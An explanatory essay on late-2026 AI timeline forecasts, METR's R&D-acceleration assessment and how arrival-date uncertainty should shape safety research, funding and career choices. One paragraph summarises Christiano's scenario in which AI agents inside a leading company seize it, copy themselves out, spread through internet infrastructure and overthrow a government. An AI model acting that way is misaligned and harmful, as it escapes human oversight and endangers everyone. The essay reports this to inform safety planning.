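# How AI Timeline Beliefs Should Shape Safety Strategy and Research Priorities

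## What AI timelines are and what forecasters believed in late 2026

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated threshold, such as matching human experts at every kind of desk work. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, have argued about these dates for years because the date affects what is worth doing now. A research programme that needs ten years to produce results does little good if the decisive systems arrive in two. If they arrive in twenty, a campaign built around the politicians and companies of 2026 may have targeted the wrong people.

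In conversation, people usually give their AI timeline as a single year, which leaves out most of what they believe. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of runaway AI progress, held a much wider view than his reputation for short timelines suggests. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's single most likely year (the mode) was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then, because his distribution has a long tail of later dates. His median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

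Someone who hears "2030" will probably plan for 2029 to 2031. Ord divides the same distribution by US presidential term, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after, and 24% to everything later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Ord's own 80% interval is wider still, from 3 to 100 years away. Ord thinks nearly everyone should hold a similarly broad distribution, since a narrow one requires confidence that many well-informed people are mistaken.

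### Thresholds, and the dates on which decisions fall

A forecast date is useful only if the forecaster defines the event being forecast. Automated AI R&D is the point at which AI systems can do AI research and development without human researchers. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. Automated AI R&D could lead to the other two within months or only after many years, depending on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI advances beyond roughly human ability.

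Ord gathers forecasts from several well-known people, and no two of them use the same threshold:

| Forecaster | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic (early 2025) | AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI learns on the job as well as a human in any white-collar role | Median 2032 |
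| Toby Ord | AI could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

That spread reflects both real disagreement about the world and differences in wording. Erdil's threshold requires AI to automate every remote job, so it would probably be met later than Patel's even if the two agreed about everything else.

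The year AI crosses a capability threshold can also differ from the year in which the important choices are made. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the arrival of a capability from its effects in the physical world, from the moment humans drop out of AI research, and from a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Most safety plans depend on that last date, which no benchmark will measure. Some choices have to be made well before any threshold. For example, a company that wants to prevent foreign spies from stealing a superhuman AI researcher has to secure its computers before it trains one. Other choices may stay open long after a threshold if progress slows or governments intervene. Ord's working rule is that a plan should produce its benefits before transformative AI arrives, because plans that mature later will probably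 be heavily disrupted.

### How the labels moved

The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed so much that older arguments have to be read with the earlier definitions in mind. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner described the change in a 2025 essay on how short "long" timelines had become. As Ord recounts it in the Forethought essay, before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 "short" meant something like 10 to 20 years, soon enough that slow preparations should start immediately. "Long" meant no sign of human-level AI for 30 years, if it came this century at all, which made work on controlling it look premature. By 2025 many staunch defenders of long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, the range once called short. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth, fell from about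 50 years to about 5 over five years.

An argument from 2020 for acting on short timelines was about 2030 to 2040, but in November 2026 "short timelines" may mean next year.

### METR's assessment and the forecasts that followed

Much of the movement that autumn began with METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. On 5 November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to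 October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

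Outsiders have to take part of this on trust because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. The case for acceleration also relies heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the record of public models alone could still be read as a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

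Even a doubling in the pace of AI progress is alarming because it implies a roughly tenfold increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the algorithmic improvements that get more out of the same hardware, so the growth rates of the two add. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers have to grow more than twice as fast as before for the total rate to double. They have to grow three times as fast if they used to supply half the growth, and Cotra uses a range of two to three. Finding multipliers takes both researchers' labour and computers to run experiments on. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so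 a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises the estimate to roughly ten. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

If each improvement in AI then speeds up the next round of research, the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But this result depends heavily on the starting number. With METR's low figure of 1.3, and again assuming that multipliers supplied half of past growth, the same steps give a labour speed-up of about 2.5 before the correction for easy ideas.

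The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had been revising its forecasts in much smaller steps. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder exists when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's dates only slightly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that stage, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put the chance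 of reaching it before 2029 at 50%. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, essentially the threshold of Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, at 35% to 65% before 2028.

Their methods give somewhat different dates. Extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028, a straight-line projection of research judgement gives the second half of 2027, and the group's full model, when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Even the most aggressive version of that model had assigned a probability of under 4% to the speed-up they now inferred. The METR assessment was the largest single reason for the change, so the new dates are also subject to its uncertainty, including the uncertainty from its redactions.

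Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, warned of an AI takeover in an interview with Patel published on 16 November. In his scenario, as summarised in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), a swarm of AI agents inside a leading company gains control of the company, copies itself out, spreads through the internet's infrastructure and overthrows the government. Christiano thought this might plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months unless people act fast, but stressed that the timing is highly uncertain. Mowshowitz reported that Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people had begun to treat a possibility as the baseline.

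### Time horizons and the sceptics

METR's second report of the month, from 20 November, updated its best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators estimate it by timing human experts on a large set of tasks, fitting a curve for the model's chance of success against task length, and finding where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work unattended. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do any eight-hour job, since the tasks are self-contained, easy to score, and mostly in software.

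Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, and found some capabilities still improving exponentially. The original plot had shown time horizons doubling every four months. The models did worse on work that takes judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models lag on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

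Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to appear, as it does when choosing a research direction. If automated research needs such judgement, fast progress on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to when it will arrive. This is one of the main reasons for expecting later dates.

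*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticizes the forecasts on different grounds, comparing them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's data give time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. METR cautions that real work is messier than test tasks, so some gap is unsurprising. If horizons double every four months, a constant gap of 33 to 41 times would delay the forecast dates by only 20 or 21 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, and if that continues, the delay would be considerably longer.

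*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated AI time horizons using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that shift moves a forecast date by a little under five months, which matters for a forecast of mid-2027 but hardly at all for a forecast of 2038.

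### The decisions a timeline can change

Outside forecasting, AI timelines matter for a few practical choices. Researchers have to decide whether to start work that needs a decade or to patch the systems companies will train next year. Advocates choose between rules that today's legislators might pass and institutions that take years to build. Funders decide how much to spend now and how much to save, and students choose between a doctorate and a job. With a distribution rather than a single date, people can estimate the chance that their work will be ready in time. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book begun now would probably still be in time. These choices also depend on leverage, the amount of good the same effort would do if AI came at a given date, which may differ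 from one date to another.

When forecasters name a year in public, people tend to treat it as a deadline for the forecast to come true, and Ord expects some of them to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes uneventfully.

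## Whether to plan as if AI will arrive soon

Many people in AI safety plan for an early arrival even though they think a later one is more likely. They reason that a year of their work would do far more good if AI arrived in 2028 than if it arrived in 2040. If it would do three times as much good, a 25% chance of the early date deserves as much weight as a 75% chance of the late one. People can therefore disagree about what to do despite having identical forecasts, or settle on the same plan despite having quite different ones.

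### The weighting rule

To find how much weight a period deserves, multiply the probability that AI arrives in it by the leverage of work aimed at it, then divide by the total so that all the weights add up to 100%:

weight = (probability × leverage) ÷ (sum of probability × leverage over all periods)

A planner can then compare two plans by multiplying the useful work each delivers in each period by that period's weight and adding up the results.

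*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post by Trevor Levin on the blog of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, replaces the probability of arrival with "decision importance", the share of the choices determining how AI turns out that fall in a given period. Important choices will come both before and after AI arrives. If humanity survives the arrival of dangerous systems, for instance, people will still have to decide what to use AI for. Planning around an arrival date leaves out these later choices because it treats the date as a deadline.

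The substitution moves the dates a good deal later. Levin defers on forecasts to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, whose views imply roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI R&D by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. But Greenblatt put only about 15% of decision importance before 2029, with 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% after that. About 60% of decision importance therefore falls after 2032, even though AI R&D is as likely as not to be fully automated by early 2031.

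### A master's degree, before and after weighting

Levin considers someone choosing between an entry-level policy job and a master's in public policy that runs from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year after graduation through 2036, after which the rest of their CV would matter more and the advantage would vanish. For simplicity, Levin assumes that they would achieve nothing while studying and that nothing else would change their effectiveness.

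If AI arrives at the end of 2033, starting work now and getting the degree first are equally good, because seven years of ordinary work equals five years at 1.4 times the rate. The degree comes out slightly ahead when Levin spreads the probability of arrival across presidential terms, and further ahead when Levin accounts for the importance of decisions. The student gives up the 15 points that fall before 2029 but gains 40% of the 45 points in 2029–36, or 18 points.

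Levin then accounts for leverage by counting work before 2029 three times as much as work in 2029–36, and work after 2036 a third as much.

| Period | Decision importance | Multiplier | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–32 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–36 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

Now the degree loses 44 points and gains back about 17. Levin compares skipping it to arriving at a fire immediately with a weaker hose.

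Levin's multipliers shift importance toward earlier years, and not only for students. If importance is spread evenly within each period, half of it falls before the end of 2034 without the multipliers, and before around the start of 2030 with them. A planner who accepts the multipliers is therefore planning around roughly the 22nd percentile of the original distribution.

Much depends on the number 3, which Levin repurposed from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey. Levin says that the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong", but that the arguments for higher ratios seem about as good as those for lower ones. The method also has a small mismatch. The importance shares describe periods in which people make decisions, whereas Levin describes the multipliers as applying to worlds in which AI arrives early or late. Some decisions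 made in 2028 will matter mainly because they affect an arrival in 2034, and a multiplier based on the special danger of early arrival should not apply to them.

### Why early arrival might offer more leverage

In a reply to Ord's essay on broad timelines, Greenblatt accepted that a distribution over dates should be wide, but thought that most people, or at least most of the best labour, should focus on short timelines anyway. This was partly because a 25% chance of automated AI R&D within two and a half years is hard to ignore, and partly because work aimed at short timelines has more leverage.

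Neglectedness is the most familiar argument for planning as if AI will arrive soon. If AI arrives in 2028, the people already working on safety will be a large share of everyone who ever works on it. With more time, as Coefficient Giving notes, world leaders and many others will probably turn to the problem, and existing projects will have longer to produce results. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill, puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, a movement with close ties to AI safety, at 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, the community would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. If the value of one more worker falls in proportion to the number already there, neglectedness alone would give a multiplier between 2 and 6, so Levin's 3 is at least a reasonable size.

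People can also prepare more effectively for AI that arrives soon. Anyone preparing for 2028 probably knows which countries and companies will build the systems, roughly how they will build them and who will be in government. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that if AI comes late, perhaps after a deep slump in the industry and from a method unrelated to today's language models, it is much less clear what to do now. The balance of power between countries is also harder to predict. This argument applies most strongly to technical research. A policy graduate can use the same skills with whatever government exists in 2035, but researchers working now on the AI of 2035 have to guess what it will be like.

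Greenblatt also argues that people think more concretely about near events and make fewer of the mistakes that come with speculating about distant ones. That may be true, but Greenblatt offers no measurement of it, and urgency can also impair judgement.

The argument from risk is more complicated. Greenblatt thinks short timelines are more dangerous and that most interventions achieve more in dangerous worlds, while conceding that this depends on how high one thinks the risk is and which interventions are best. There are good reasons to expect more danger if AI comes early. Taylor and MacAskill expect a faster takeoff in that case, which would leave institutions less time to react. It would also weaken safety methods in which trusted, less capable models supervise more capable ones, because the capability gap would grow quickly. But they also think early AI could be safer in one respect,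 because current models learn a great deal about human values from training on human writing, and a later kind of AI might lack that head start.

If the overall chance of catastrophe is low, much of it probably comes from worlds where AI arrives unusually early. Delaney suggests that the median catastrophic world might then fall at about the 20th percentile of timelines, so someone who cares mainly about preventing catastrophe should focus on timelines about that short. If the chance of catastrophe is very high, they should focus on long timelines instead, because humanity then survives mostly in worlds where AI takes a long time to arrive, and work in those worlds is more likely to make a difference. Card players call this "playing to your outs", which means playing as if you will draw one of the few cards that can save your hand.

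Delaney links this to a "logistic success curve". If a given amount of good work multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, whatever the starting odds, then a small effort raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success without that work. The reversal happens at *p* = 50%, where this product is largest. It shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%.

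If the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 50% if AI comes early and 80% if it comes late, multiplying each by the corresponding chance of a takeover gives 0.25 and 0.16, so early work has about 1.6 times the leverage. If the chances are instead 5% and 50%, the products are about 0.05 and 0.25, and early work has only a fifth of the leverage. Early arrival is more dangerous in both cases. Higher risk alone would also be unlikely to produce a multiplier of 3. Even if the chance of avoiding a takeover with early arrival were exactly 50%, where the product is largest, late arrival would have to be more than 90% safe.

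The last argument is that work for late arrival can wait. If AI has not arrived by 2030, people can start preparing for 2040 then, but nobody can go back and do the work that should have been done by 2028. Greenblatt also expects work for short timelines to transfer fairly well if AI turns out to be slow, and to do little harm. Work for long timelines seems to transfer less well to short ones in practice. Taylor and MacAskill partly agree, because research aimed at an early date also builds a community that can later turn to other problems.

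The exceptions are projects that take many years. A movement that needs fifteen years to grow has to start fifteen years before AI arrives. Short-timeline work can also do harm if AI comes late. For example, a company that expects powerful AI soon can use that expectation to justify building it first, and so speed up everyone else.

### What more time makes possible

The field's growth makes early work more neglected, but it also makes later resources larger. A funder whose money grows as fast as the field can fund the same share of it in 2035 as in 2027, so for that funder the neglectedness multiplier falls back to 1. Researchers cannot save their 2027 working hours for later, except by using them to train other people. Forethought adds that a fast-moving field would run short of talent before money, because few projects could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars at short notice.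 With a slower takeoff, funders might also have a long period in which they could pay for large amounts of human-level AI labour, under human control, to work on safety. However, the movement could shrink, lose its money or drift from its aims, and governments may enter the field faster than any private fund can grow.

People also learn more about what to work on as time passes. In the last few years, researchers have for the first time studied in depth how a small group might use AI to stage a coup, or how people might gradually lose influence as AI takes over their economic and political roles. In another ten years, they could find equally serious problems that nobody has yet described. If so, much of the work people are rushing to do on the problems known today is misdirected.

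Some work can only succeed slowly. Delaney's examples are certain international agreements, which require many steps in sequence, and movement building, where results come after years of exponential growth. Many people in AI safety are also early in careers that are advancing quickly, and they will have far more influence in 2035 than in 2027. Advocates who think the Trump administration is unlikely to listen to them on AI regulation may do better to plan for later administrations.

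In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin (2026) reports that Ord accepts much of the case for focusing on short timelines, agreeing that such work is more concrete and more neglected, and that it targets the period when society is least prepared. But Ord rejects telling everyone to choose projects with results in the next year or two. The chance that AI comes first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by 20% or even 50%, but that hardly matters if the project would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as a shorter one.

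Ord's percentages cover only the chance of being too late, not the leverage multiplier. To include it, suppose a short project does three units of good if AI arrives within five years and one unit if it arrives later, while a long project does good only if AI arrives later. At a 50% chance of early arrival, the short project's expected value is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 units. The long project has only a 50% chance of mattering, so it would have to do four units of good to match that. At a 20% chance of early arrival, it would have to do only 1.75. A long project that does ten units is clearly better in both cases, but it is hard to know in advance which projects will do that much good, and many slow ones don't.

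Delaney finds it hard to weigh these considerations overall, but thinks the reasons for focusing on shorter timelines are slightly stronger and suggests acting on about the 30th percentile of one's timelines. On Greenblatt's forecast for automated AI R&D, that would be around spring 2029. This shifts the focus toward early dates less than Levin's multipliers do. Even among people who share a forecast, Delaney expects staff at frontier AI companies and in key government posts to focus on very early dates, and high-school students to focus on later ones.

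### Taylor and MacAskill's estimate

The arguments so far mostly concern how much a person can reduce the chance of catastrophe. In their January 2026 Forethought note, Taylor and MacAskill also consider how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. If *P* is the chance of avoiding a takeover and *V* is the value of the future in that case, the expected value is *P* × *V*. Takeover impact is the increase in *P* that someone brings about, multiplied by *V*. Trajectory impact is the increase in *V* that someone brings about, for example by preventing a coup or improving public reasoning, multiplied by *P*. The impact of work on either factor therefore depends partly on the other factor, which the person doing the work does not control.

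They compare three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely automates it first, takeoff is fast, and the world looks much as it does now, with no binding international agreements on transformative AI. In the 2035 scenario, the United States probably still leads, though perhaps through different companies or a government project, and institutions have had years to get used to AI. In the 2045 scenario, China is as likely to lead as the United States, AI is used throughout the economy, and takeoff is probably slower still.

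To estimate *V*, each author gave probabilities for four conditions that a near-best future would need. Each probability assumes that there has been no AI takeover and that the conditions above it in the table hold. (A fifth term, the chance of a near-best future once all four hold, they set to 1 for every scenario.)

| Condition | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
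|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold enough power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No major failure in reflecting on values or combining them | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product (*V*) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

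"Extreme concentration" means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The last condition covers a society that fixes its values too early, adopts ideas that corrupt them, or cannot strike bargains between people who want different things. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 printed in the note, but the correction doesn't change the order of the scenarios.

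The 2035 product is 1.29 times the 2027 product for Taylor and 1.54 times for MacAskill. Someone who could reduce the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk there by at least about 1.3 points on Taylor's numbers, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. The 2035 product is also 1.93 times the 2045 product for Taylor (1.75 after the correction) and 1.58 times for MacAskill.

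Taylor explains one row of the table in enough detail to check. The reasoning depends on a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, with a 50% risk that extreme concentration of power follows, and the United States an 85% chance, with a 22% risk of a coup. The combined risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. By 2035 the American coup risk has fallen to 10%, but China's chance of the lead has risen to 30%, and the two changes nearly cancel. China's growing chance of the lead is also the main reason both authors rate 2045 so low.

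The note names extreme concentration of power as the main drawback of short timelines, but in the table that row contributes little to the gap between 2027 and 2035, a factor of 1.05 in Taylor's estimate and 1.08 in MacAskill's. The rows on good values and on reflection contribute 1.14 and 1.10 for Taylor, and about 1.2 each for MacAskill. Some of this larger contribution still reflects concentrated power, since a world run by a hundred people passes the test in the power row but may do badly on values. However, the estimates in these two rows have the least support. Taylor calls the numbers in both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about the one for reflection. Taylor and MacAskill also differ by more than a factor of three on the chance of good enough values, far more than either thinks that chance varies between scenarios.

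A small change in the estimates would reverse the order. If Taylor had put the 2027 figures in those two rows eight points higher, at 65% and 58%, the 2027 future would have come out slightly ahead of the 2035 one. The authors acknowledge that with a slightly different model, or on a different day, they could easily have found the highest value on short timelines. They had expected later futures to be better because early arrival seemed so chaotic, but became unsure once they considered how much more likely a Chinese lead becomes with time. They think the conceptual point, that the calculation should include the value of the future, matters more than the numbers.

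Taylor and MacAskill's advice depends on the kind of work. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably focus on the earlier dates, because Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that such people could reduce takeover risk by 30% to 50% more in those scenarios. Funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, when they can spend large sums well. People trying to improve the long-run future rather than prevent a takeover should tentatively focus on dates like 2045, because their work is useful only if humanity avoids a takeover, which Taylor and MacAskill think is more likely if AI arrives later. It is unclear whether these people could also achieve more in that case. They would know more and have more money, but they would probably have less influence over whoever was building the AI, especially a government or a Chinese company.

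### Which premises carry the argument

In Levin's example the early multiplier does nearly all the work. If it is *m*, the degree costs 15 × *m* points and brings back 18, so the student should enrol only if *m* is below 1.2. The multiplier for the years after 2036 does not affect the choice, because the degree has no effect by then. Keeping that one at a third and varying the first gives the following:

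| Multiplier before 2029 | Weights (before 2029 / 2029–32 / 2033–36 / later) | Points lost by studying | Points gained | Boost needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 / 34 / 27 / 18% | 20 | 25 | 33% |
| 3 | 44 / 24 / 19 / 13% | 44 | 17 | 100% |
| 5 | 56 / 19 / 15 / 10% | 56 | 14 | 167% |

At a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double the graduate's effectiveness to be worth doing. Someone who thought the survey answers were twice as high as they should be would use a multiplier of 1.5 and still skip the degree. The decision is therefore less sensitive to errors in the survey answers than one might expect, provided that early work has any real advantage.

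Taylor and MacAskill's ratios weaken the case for skipping the degree. If Levin's 3 measures only how much a person can reduce takeover risk, it should be divided by 1.29 to 1.54 to account for the better future after a 2035 arrival. That leaves a multiplier between 1.9 and 2.3, which still favors skipping the degree. This is only a rough check, because the two sets of dates do not line up exactly. Skipping the degree makes sense only if early work reduces risk at least about 1.55 to 1.85 times as much as later work. Neglectedness alone could make early work that much more effective if the field grows faster than the bottom of its historical range, but not for a pessimist who thinks early arrival is almost hopeless.

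The result is also sensitive to the 15% of decision importance that Greenblatt placed before 2029. If that share were 5% and the gain from later periods up to 2036 stayed at 18 points, the student would lose only 15 points at a multiplier of 3, so the degree would be the better choice. A slightly higher share would make the leverage argument unnecessary. If the later shares shrink in proportion, the loss outweighs the gain even at a multiplier of 1 once the share reaches about 17.5%, and is twice the gain at 30%.

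Greenblatt gave the 15% figure before November 2026, when the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The early share of decision importance need not rise as much as the capability forecasts, since many decisions come after the capability arrives, but anyone who accepts even part of the change in forecasts would find it hard to keep that share at 15%. The case for acting on short timelines then depends less on disputed multipliers and more on whether the November forecasts are right.

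These arguments don't settle the question for people who want to improve the long-run future. Their multiplier before 2029 may well be below 1, because an early takeover would wipe out whatever they had achieved. Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large share of all work might belong in improving the future, and that this work might have more leverage if AI comes late. Greenblatt accepted neither claim, but was very uncertain about both.

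## Spreading effort across possible arrival dates

Levin's multipliers put 44% of the weight on the years before 2029, 24% on 2029–32, 19% on 2033–36 and 13% on everything later. To divide people and money using these weights, a planner also has to know how fast returns diminish, because the hundredth person preparing for 2028 will probably add less than the tenth.

### How the split follows from the returns

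Suppose a field produces *f*(*x*) units of useful work by putting a share *x* of its effort into preparing for a given period. The total value is the sum of weight × *f*(*x*) over the four periods. At the best split, moving a little effort from one period to another gains nothing, so weight × *f*′(*x*) must be equal for every period that gets any effort. Here *f*′(*x*) is the extra useful work per unit of added effort.

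If returns are logarithmic, *f*′(*x*) is 1/*x*, so weight ÷ *x* must be the same for every period and the shares equal the weights. With square-root returns, *f*′(*x*) is proportional to 1/√*x*, so √*x* must be proportional to the weight, and the shares are proportional to the squared weights. Weights of 44, 24, 19 and 13 then give shares of about 64%, 19%, 12% and 6% (the total is 101% because of rounding). With constant returns, each extra unit of effort is worth as much as the first, so the planner should move everyone to the period with the largest weight.

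| Returns | Effect of doubling the effort on a period | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Adds the same amount each time | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Square-root | Multiplies the useful work by 1.4 | 64% | 19% | 12% | 6% |
| Constant | Doubles the useful work | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This illustration is too rough to guide staffing across a field. The weights are approximate, and the logarithmic formula oddly treats a period with no effort as infinitely bad. It is also unclear which row is closest to the truth. Returns fall because the best projects usually get funded first. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a field with more promising projects than people to work on them, which suggests that returns are falling slowly. Some projects also need a minimum size; for example,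 a treaty campaign with half the staff it needs may achieve nothing.

The exact split matters less than the table suggests. If the square-root row is right and a planner uses the logarithmic split by mistake, the field still gets 98% of the best possible value. Dividing effort equally among the four periods, which ignores the forecast, gets 91%. Putting all effort into the years before 2029 gets about 80%.

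### Why waiting for the date won't work

Ord thinks the arrival date is very unlikely to become clear while there is still time to act on it, so a field can't avoid spreading its effort by waiting. By the time the uncertainty lifts, Ord expects that only crude, hurried responses will be left. The Forethought essay also warns officials against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as normal just because experts also find it credible that it won't.

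Kokotajlo's forecasts show how much a well-informed person's date can move. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median was 2029 in early 2022, 2027 by that December, and still 2027 in January 2025. In early 2026 it was 2030, and in November the group's forecasts moved sharply earlier again. The forecasts use somewhat different thresholds, which may explain part of the movement. On these forecasts, a project that began in early 2022 and was due to finish in early 2027 would have looked comfortably early, then barely in time, then comfortably early again, then barely in time once more.

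### Planning for 2028 and for 2035

Ord's distribution, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, includes scenarios that need quite different preparations. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be much the same as today, and Ord would guess that a company had recklessly started a loop of AI improving AI.

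By 2035 there will have been two more US presidential elections. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote, so the technology could easily change as much again. A burst bubble may have wiped out today's leading companies. American export controls on chips may have backfired by giving China 13 years and a strong reason to build its own chip industry. China may also have invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips. Unemployment could be above 10%, with voters demanding rules that no legislature would pass now. People who warned about AI may have lost influence because so many years passed without the changes they described.

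Ord concludes that the field should be more open to plans that would fail today, less keen on plans tailored to today's companies and politicians, and slower to compromise its values to please whoever is in charge. It should also spend less time on the daily news about who is ahead. Ord gave Wiblin (2026) the example of a European alternative to the American AI companies. Starting one would be pointless with two years left, but could be the most important project of all with ten.

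This argument supports investing in adaptable people and institutions much more than writing detailed plans for 2035 now. The more the world of 2035 differs from today's, the harder it is to prepare for in detail, as Delaney's point about predictability implied.

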